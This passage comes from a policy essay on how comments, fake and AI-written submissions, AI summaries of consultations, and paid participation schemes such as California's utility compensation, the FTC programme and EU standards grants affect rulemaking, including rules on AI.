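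*Formalizing the Theory* criticises Libgober's model because every rule that attracts comments changes in it, which doesn't happen in reality. The paper suggests that groups are often uncertain about what an agency wants or whether they can change its mind. Even so, the air pollution study's finding that 83% of changes weakened rules may misstate industry's gains. It would overstate them if the EPA had made its drafts too strict on purpose, and understate them if companies had already softened the drafts. The second seems more likely, given how many contacts took place before publication.

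### How the law affects revision

A court can send a rule back to the agency if officials failed to answer a significant comment. This gives an outsider with one good argument some power, whatever its budget. It also gives well-funded commenters a reason to raise as many objections as they can.

Courts also require a final rule to be a "logical outgrowth" of the draft, which roughly means that someone who read the draft should have been able to foresee the change. If not, the agency must publish a new draft and take comments again. The test protects people who saw nothing in the draft worth commenting on, but it also discourages agencies from learning much during the comment period. Both Krawiec and Wagner et al. describe agencies trying to nearly finish a rule before publishing the draft, which moves the real bargaining to the earlier stage.

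The test may also favour deletions over additions. Suppose an agency proposes to make AI developers check models for cyber abilities and for help with chemical weapons. If developers persuade it to drop the chemical weapons requirement, few people could claim surprise, since the draft had put that requirement up for debate. But if a civil society group persuades it to add a requirement on biological weapons, a developer could argue that the draft gave no warning. Wagner and colleagues suggest this as one reason the EPA accepted more requests to weaken rules than to strengthen them. An agency can reduce the problem by describing stricter alternatives in the draft and asking for views on them.

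The FRONTIER Act would apply both requirements to federal AI rules. NIST's guidance is voluntary, so NIST can add a new test after the comment period without starting again.

### Did the comments make the rules better?

These studies measure access well and influence fairly well, but none counts the errors commenters corrected or the scientific evidence they added. The EPA's reliance on industry suggests that companies supplied some corrections and evidence. One official told Coglianese that, without industry's help, his colleagues would write "ridiculous" rules from textbooks because they didn't fully understand what they were regulating.

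*A Retrospective Study of EPA's Air Toxics Program* examined five of the costliest air toxics rules and provides some evidence on whether the finished rules worked. Printing plants and pulp and paper mills substantially reduced their toxic emissions between the publication of the final rule and the compliance deadline, though the mills' reductions fell short of the EPA's expectations. These results don't show what the comments contributed, because nobody knows how the original drafts would have performed. A companion article, *Retrospective Analyses Are Hard*, explains that researchers seldom have detailed enough data to judge even the final rules.

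Court decisions are a poor measure of whether rules are sound. Wagner found in *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings* that only 8% of the 90 air toxics rules reached a court judgment. The others may have been sound, or their opponents may have settled or lacked the money to sue. Whether a rule is challenged in court also depends on who runs the rulemaking. Bellodi, Morelli and colleagues (2026) found in *Personnel is Policy* that rules overseen by officials politically at odds with the president drew more negative comments and were more likely to end up in court.

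Judges also consider whether a rule is lawful and properly explained, but a lawful rule can still work badly, so a ruling may be weak evidence of a rule's quality. District judges ruled against the debit card cap in 2013 and 2025, and an appeals court upheld most of it in 2014. The dispute was largely about which costs Congress had allowed the Fed to count, not whether 21 cents was good for shoppers or banks.

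### Form letters and fake comments

Regulators can receive many comments that contain very little advice. Before agencies drafted the Volcker Rule, a council of financial regulators asked for the public's views and received about 8,000 letters. Krawiec found that 91% were versions of one form letter from a group of public interest organisations. Private individuals wrote another 515 letters in their own words, averaging 86 words each, while the longest industry comment was 19,500 words. Many of these individuals were furious with the banks, but their letters gave officials almost no help in deciding which trades to prohibit.

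Form letters show that an issue matters to people, or at least that someone can mobilise them. *Public Pressure*, another chapter of Judge-Lord's dissertation, found that 100 organisations had mobilised over 80% of public comments, and that most of those organisations were public interest advocacy groups, not fronts for companies. Campaigns by private interests were more strongly associated with success, but the dissertation's *Conclusion* notes that private interests may have campaigned mainly where they expected to win.

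The best-known case of fake comments concerned net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules and received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies had funded a campaign that produced about 8.5 million comments supporting repeal. Its contractors often made up people's consent or used their names without permission, but investigators did not find that the companies knew of the fraud. A 19-year-old college student submitted another 7.7 million comments opposing repeal, using invented names.

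The FCC repealed the rules and said it had relied on the substance of the comments, not their number. A few substantive comments mattered more in court. In 2019 an appeals court upheld most of the repeal but ordered the agency to reconsider the repeal's effect on public safety, an issue that a California county and its fire service had raised. The FCC responded to the concern but kept the repeal.

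### AI-written comments

The fake net neutrality comments were fairly easy to spot, because many repeated the same text. Language models can give each comment different wording. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used an early model to write 1,001 comments on a proposal to change Idaho's Medicaid programme and submitted them to a federal website. They made up more than half of all comments received. People asked to distinguish them from real comments did no better than chance. Weiss then told officials what he had done so that they could disregard the comments.

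In June 2025 Southern California's regional air quality agency narrowly rejected rules to encourage a shift away from gas furnaces and water heaters, after receiving more than 20,000 opposing comments. The Los Angeles Times reported in early 2026 that the comments had come through CiviClick, a campaigning platform that advertises its use of AI. Agency staff contacted a few of the supposed senders, and at least three said they had not written the comments. The comments may not have decided the vote, since the gas industry had also lobbied against the rules.

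AI can also help people with something useful to contribute but little time. A clinic worker could describe a problem in everyday language and have a model find the relevant clause and draft a comment. A ban on AI-written comments would take this help away from small groups and would be nearly impossible to enforce. An agency could instead verify that commenters are real people or organisations and give no weight to the number of comments on each side. Neither step would stop a company from submitting hundreds of plausible but weak technical objections that officials would have to read.

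### AI summaries of consultations

Senior officials rarely read every comment. According to Libgober, junior lawyers at the Fed often sorted them by theme, and some agencies pay contractors to do it. An AI summary should therefore be compared with this human filtering, which also loses information.

The British government has tested a tool called Consult, which groups consultation responses into themes. In 2025 it processed more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, and officials reported that its themes were very similar to those found by human reviewers. This is encouraging for measuring how common a view is, but it doesn't show that the tool can recognise an important technical point that only one person makes.

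Canada used AI to analyse comments from a larger consultation, on a new national AI strategy. Its innovation department took comments for a month in October 2025 and received more than 11,300 submissions. It analysed them with several companies' language models and published a summary early in 2026. Companies that sell such models have a stake in the strategy, which is a reason to let outsiders check the results, though there is no sign that any company influenced the summary.

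If the models consistently misread one group's views, staff who read 500 submissions chosen at random would probably notice. But if only one submission among 11,300 identified a serious flaw, those staff would have about a 4% chance of seeing it. Agencies could ask the models to list unusual points separately from common themes and have a specialist read that list. They could also publish the submissions with the summary, so that commenters could check whether it included their arguments and complain if it didn't. NIST, whose staff may use AI to summarise comments, could do this for its testing guidance.

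## Paying under-resourced groups to take part

Rich organisations are more likely than poor ones to comment on US banking rules, and a group that wants to follow the EU's AI standards committee closely needs at least one full-time employee. Some governments have tried to narrow this gap by paying for under-resourced groups to take part. The longest-running schemes cover utility prices, consumer protection, finance and technical standards. They have helped groups attend, but there is much less evidence that the money changed the rules.

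### California's utility regulator

In 1981, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates privately owned electricity, gas, water and telephone companies, began paying outside groups to take part in its proceedings. State law has governed the programme since 1985. The California Legislature wanted the programme to encourage every group with a stake in utility regulation to participate.

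To qualify for payment, a group must be a "customer", which legally includes organisations whose bylaws authorise them to represent residential customers. It must also show that taking part unpaid would cause significant financial hardship, which for a group means that each member has little at stake compared with the cost of the case. A household that might save $10 a year has no reason to hire a lawyer, even if a million households would save the same amount. According to the CPUC's *Requirements for Awards of Compensation*, the group files a notice describing what it plans to do and estimating how much it will request.

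The group normally gets its money only after the commission has decided the case or a phase of it. It must itemise its work and explain how it made a "substantial contribution", meaning that it substantially helped the commission reach its decision. The commission can award money to a group even if it adopted only part of the group's argument. The utility pays the award and may raise its rates to recover the money. In a case that affected many utilities, the CPUC paid from a programme fund instead.

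In a hypothetical case, a group asks for $80,000 to cover 300 hours of a lawyer's time at $250 an hour and $5,000 for an expert. The commission finds that 60 of the hours duplicated another group's work and deducts $15,000. If the utility recovers the remaining $65,000 from four million customers, each pays less than two cents for this award, though customers also pay for all the other awards.

Two awards tested the meaning of "substantial contribution". TURN, a consumer group, and the Center for Accessible Technology, which works for people with disabilities, took part in a complex review of a telecommunications merger. The commission dismissed the case as moot for reasons unrelated to the review, but still paid both groups. In *New Cingular Wireless PCS, LLC v. Public Utilities Commission*, AT&T affiliates challenged the awards, arguing that neither group had helped the commission make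 an order or decision. Under a strict reading of the test, a group could do excellent work and go unpaid because the companies abandoned their merger.

In a review that began in 1997, the CPUC refused to replace the test with one of "good faith" participation, saying the change would make the test meaningless as a means of accountability. It also rejected an end date for the programme, reasoning that the payments would stop by themselves if groups stopped contributing.

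The California test ties payment to influence, which most funding schemes do not. But the commission itself judges whether a group influenced its decision, and it might have reached the same decision without the group. The test also gives groups an incentive to make arguments the commission is likely to accept. In a report based on interviews and case studies in several states, the Environmental Defense Fund concluded that such programmes improve the evidence before regulators. The Fund is itself an advocacy group, and interviews can't show how the same cases would have ended without the payments.

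Late payment is hard on the smallest groups, which must cover their staff's wages while they wait and may never be paid. Clean Coalition (2020), a non-profit that promotes local renewable energy, objected when a judge proposed to deny it payment. It said that the commission had consistently paid it under earlier decisions and had not found it ineligible until November 2018. The commission's review had invited legislation to support periodic payments, which would shorten the wait but make it harder to withhold money for poor work.

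### The Federal Trade Commission's experiment

In 1975 Congress gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers from unfair business practices, the power to pay people to take part in its rulemaking. Applicants had to represent an interest that would otherwise lack adequate representation and that the FTC needed to hear to make a fair decision. They also had to be unable to afford the cost of taking part. The FTC had not asked for this power and had no office ready to run the programme.

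In *Funding Public Participation In Agency Proceedings*, the law professor Barry Boyer evaluated the programme's first four years. By the end of January 1979, the FTC had authorised about $1.8 million for 17 rulemakings, on subjects such as funerals, used cars and advertising to children. Nearly half was for lawyers and related costs. About 65% of the money went to eight groups, and groups that applied at least three times succeeded more than 80% of the time.

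Boyer compared the witnesses at hearings before the 1975 law with those at the first nine hearings after it:

| Witnesses | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 52% | 37% |
| Government officials | 15% | 20% |
| Experts | 12% | 20% |
| Consumers and their groups | 16% | 18% |
| Others | 5% | 6% |

The programme can explain only a little of this change. In a survey of witnesses at seven proceedings, 6% expected a consumer group to pay their expenses, while 22% expected a trade association to do so.

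The money made more difference to legal representation. Lawyers for the paid groups were often more experienced than the FTC's own and asked witnesses questions that its staff had not fully explored. In the first two rulemakings to reach oral argument before the commissioners, seven consumer representatives spoke, compared with nine from industry. But at the earlier stage, when participants proposed which issues the hearings should cover, consumer representatives made only one proposal across the seven proceedings, while industry made 78.

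The FTC paid two consumer groups to take part when it considered a proposal to lift bans on advertising eyeglass prices. The California Citizen Action Group surveyed consumers and found that truthful advertising helped them make reasoned choices. San Francisco Consumer Action studied Arizona, where price advertising was already legal. It found hardly any advertising and no narrowing of the range of prices, and warned that the rule might do little good. The groups argued publicly over each other's methods, which gave officials evidence for and against the proposal. The FTC's staff and the official who presided over the hearings also relied on the California Citizen Action Group's point about the weakness of state regulation.

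This is good evidence that paid groups influenced the FTC's analysis, but Boyer could not tell whether they changed its final rules, because the FTC had finished only a few rules by the time his study ended and several participants often wanted the same result. He concluded that the paid groups generally performed as competently as the unpaid participants. The commissioners he interviewed valued the paid groups' work, while staff opinions ranged from "terrific" to "fairly worthless".

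### Why the FTC programme ended

The newspaper columnist James J. Kilpatrick called the programme a "slush fund", and Senator Alan Simpson reportedly described the groups it paid as "kept critics". Both men had some grounds, because the paid consumer groups mostly supported the rules that FTC staff had proposed. All nine experts in Boyer's survey who had received money from a consumer group favoured the rule in question. The FTC staff's own spending was just as one-sided, with 45 of the 48 experts paid only by the staff in favour.

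But the groups' agreement with the staff did not always last. In the funeral and hearing aid rulemakings, new staff took over after the hearings and recommended much weaker rules. The paid groups then opposed the staff, and by then no newcomer could have learned the record well enough to defend the original proposals.

Not all the money went to consumer groups. The FTC authorised $83,511 for the National Hearing Aid Society, which represented hearing aid dealers. The requirement that applicants be unable to pay worked, at least in this case, because the society then raised money from its own members and so could not use $34,364 of the award, which left it with at most $49,147.

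In 1980 the US Congress capped payments at $75,000 per participant in any rulemaking and $50,000 in any year, and reserved a quarter of the fund for small businesses. Boyer expected the caps to spread the money more widely but make representation less effective, because new groups would have to learn what experienced ones already knew. Congress repealed the power to pay participants in 1994.

Boyer traced the hostility partly to the FTC itself, whose ambitious rules had angered many industries. He also blamed the law for not specifying whether it was meant to support technically competent advocates or broad grassroots participation. Other agencies had tried similar payments in the 1970s, but the movement soon faded and Congress never passed a general policy, according to testimony published by FERC (2021), the federal energy regulator.

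### Finance Watch

After the 2008 financial crisis, some European politicians worried that banks were almost the only organised voice on new financial rules. In April 2011 nearly 30 organisations, including Oxfam and the consumer group BEUC, announced they would join a new lobby called Finance Watch, according to The Express Tribune's *Revolution* (2011). It held its founding assembly in Brussels that June. *Greens welcome founding of new independent finance watchdog* (2011), a press release from the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament, called Finance Watch a "counter-power" to the industry.

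At the end of that year, the European Commission launched a pilot project to fund financial expertise outside the industry. From 2012 to 2015, the Commission gave yearly operating grants, which help with general running costs, to Finance Watch and to Better Finance, a group for individual investors. Since 2016 it has instead given action grants, which pay for specific projects and probably leave a group less free to respond to an unexpected proposal.

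There is little public evidence on whether this money changed any financial law. According to Greens/EFA's *New regulation will help protect public interest in the financial sector*, the Commission evaluated the grants in 2015 and found that both groups added value to policymaking. But the Commission was judging its own grants, and the Greens had supported Finance Watch from the start. A group can also "add value" by explaining a problem clearly to officials, even if they do not act on it. As with the companies that lobbied on the EU Code, a better test of influence would also count the groups' failed requests.

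### EU grants for technical standards

The EU also funds the four organisations with reserved places in European standards work. The companies that employ most of the technical experts have their own interests to protect, and the grants are meant to balance them. EISMEA's *Support to organisations representing Small and Medium-sized Enterprises (SMEs) and societal stakeholders* (2026), an invitation from the agency that manages the grants, makes €5.8 million available. The division in this table applies the indicative percentages from the previous year's call, EISMEA's *Representation of SMEs, consumers, environmental interests and social interests in European standardisation* (2025):

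| Interest | Organisation | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small firms | Small Business Standards | 35% | €2.03 million |
| Consumers | ANEC | 30% | €1.74 million |
| Environment | ECOS | 25% | €1.45 million |
| Workers | ETUC | 10% | €0.58 million |

The grants cover up to 95% of eligible costs. They pay for legal and technical expertise, studies, training and attendance at committees. AI is one of several named fields, which include telecommunications and car charging, so each organisation has to decide how much of its grant to spend on AI. ETUC's share would pay for about seven posts at average Belgian labour costs if ETUC spent nothing on travel or outside experts, and those seven people would have to cover every field.

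The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2025) found the law behind these grants "moderately effective" at increasing participation by small firms and civil society, but reported that these groups' real impact was often considered limited. This is the clearest finding from any of the schemes that groups can attend without having much influence. The evaluation attributed the problem partly to a lack of resources and skills, so it doesn't establish that larger grants would fail.

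ANEC (2025) agreed that money was short. Its EU funding was worth about €400,000 less in real terms than in 2007, despite a larger workload. It said that even dedicated outside funding would not let it match multinationals on the AI standards committee. ANEC had an obvious interest in asking for more money, but it also asked for an inexpensive change, a duty to assess what participation achieves and not only whether standards bodies have tried to include people.

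Much of the shortage of consumer representatives is at the national level. CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012* reports that consumer representation is still limited in many of the national committees whose members vote on European standards. A consumer expert funded from Brussels can argue in a working group but cannot replace 20 missing national representatives.

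### Objections to paid participation

Groups that depend on a government for money may hesitate to criticise it. ANEC says that it has no alternative to EU funding, and applicants for the grants must align their work plans with the EU's standards strategy. Yet ANEC has publicly opposed the Commission's emphasis on speed and called for a permanent, independent body to replace the consultants who check draft standards. Outsiders can't know what other criticisms it decided not to make. Several years of guaranteed funding, or an independent body to award the grants, would reduce the pressure to hold back criticism.

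Others object to spending public money on one side of an argument. Brussels Signal's *EC found bankrolling pressure groups to lobby against industry* (2025) criticised an EU grant of nearly €1.2 million to a health project that also campaigned against companies. In the 1970s the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to pay participants without clear approval from Congress, because it considered such payments public support for a private viewpoint. The FTC's chairman answered similar criticism by pointing out that companies could deduct participation costs from taxable income, so taxpayers were already helping to pay for the other side.

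The funder must also decide who counts as a representative. At the eyeglass hearings, an industry lawyer asked a witness from San Francisco Consumer Action how many of its 3,200 members had approved its position. She said a team of about 20 had worked on the study and there had been no election. Boyer thought it unreasonable to expect a group to poll its members on every technical question. He suggested checking instead that the group raises a substantial part of its income from members or the public and tells them what it is advocating, so that unhappy supporters can leave.

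The EU instead requires each organisation to have a mandate from national non-profits in at least two-thirds of the member states, and the agency expected to choose one organisation for each interest and type of grant. The mandate requirement guards against funding groups with no following, but it would also make it very hard for a new organisation with better technical knowledge to qualify. ANEC wants the law to name the funded organisations, which would help them plan but make them even harder to replace.

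Paying groups by the hour can reward them for volume. California's requirement of a substantial contribution partly addresses this, since a group can't expect payment for 200 pages that did not help the commission. The FTC had weaker controls and did not set up general audits until the end of the period Boyer studied. But a strict test favours experienced groups that know what an agency finds useful, which was one reason the FTC's money went to so few groups.

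There is only weak evidence that paid participants slow a process down. In the seven FTC proceedings, industry filed 104 of the 107 motions made before the hearings, and consumer representatives filed two. European standards take six years on average, and the Commission's evaluation attributes the delays to causes such as cumbersome procedures and poor drafts, not to the funded groups. Half of the six years goes on drafting and reaching consensus, which does take longer when more people are heard, but the funded groups are a small minority on most committees and can't cause much of that delay.

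### Money and access in AI

Recent European proposals would help small developers more clearly than civil society. At a March 2026 hearing, a representative of the small business association SMEunited asked for dedicated money in the EU's next long-term budget for bodies such as Small Business Standards, according to the EESC (2026), an EU advisory body. In October the Commission proposed a new standards law that would require national bodies to reduce small firms' participation costs, as Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026) reported. The law would also strengthen duties to include civil society and give everyone free access to standards developed under EU law, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*.

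Lower fees would help a small developer join, but staff time is the larger cost, and the reports on the proposal mention no new grants to cover it. The proposal would also cut the average time for a standard from six years to four. A shorter process costs less to follow, but a group with one AI specialist may have to respond to several drafts at once.

Funding also doesn't give outsiders everything they need to judge an AI test. San Francisco Consumer Action could check a prediction about eyeglass advertising by going to Arizona and looking at prices. A consumer group could similarly use an EU grant to commission a study of a chatbot already on sale. But the grant would not give it access to an unreleased model, the developer's records of misuse or the secret questions in a government benchmark. Developers and agencies control that access and could provide it to a few qualified evaluators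 under confidentiality rules.

Most civil society groups have nobody to run the tests, so access without money would be of little use to them. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest US developers to hire licensed independent verifiers, which could address both the access and the funding problems for those firms. But the act would not fund consumer groups to question whether a verifier had chosen the right tests.
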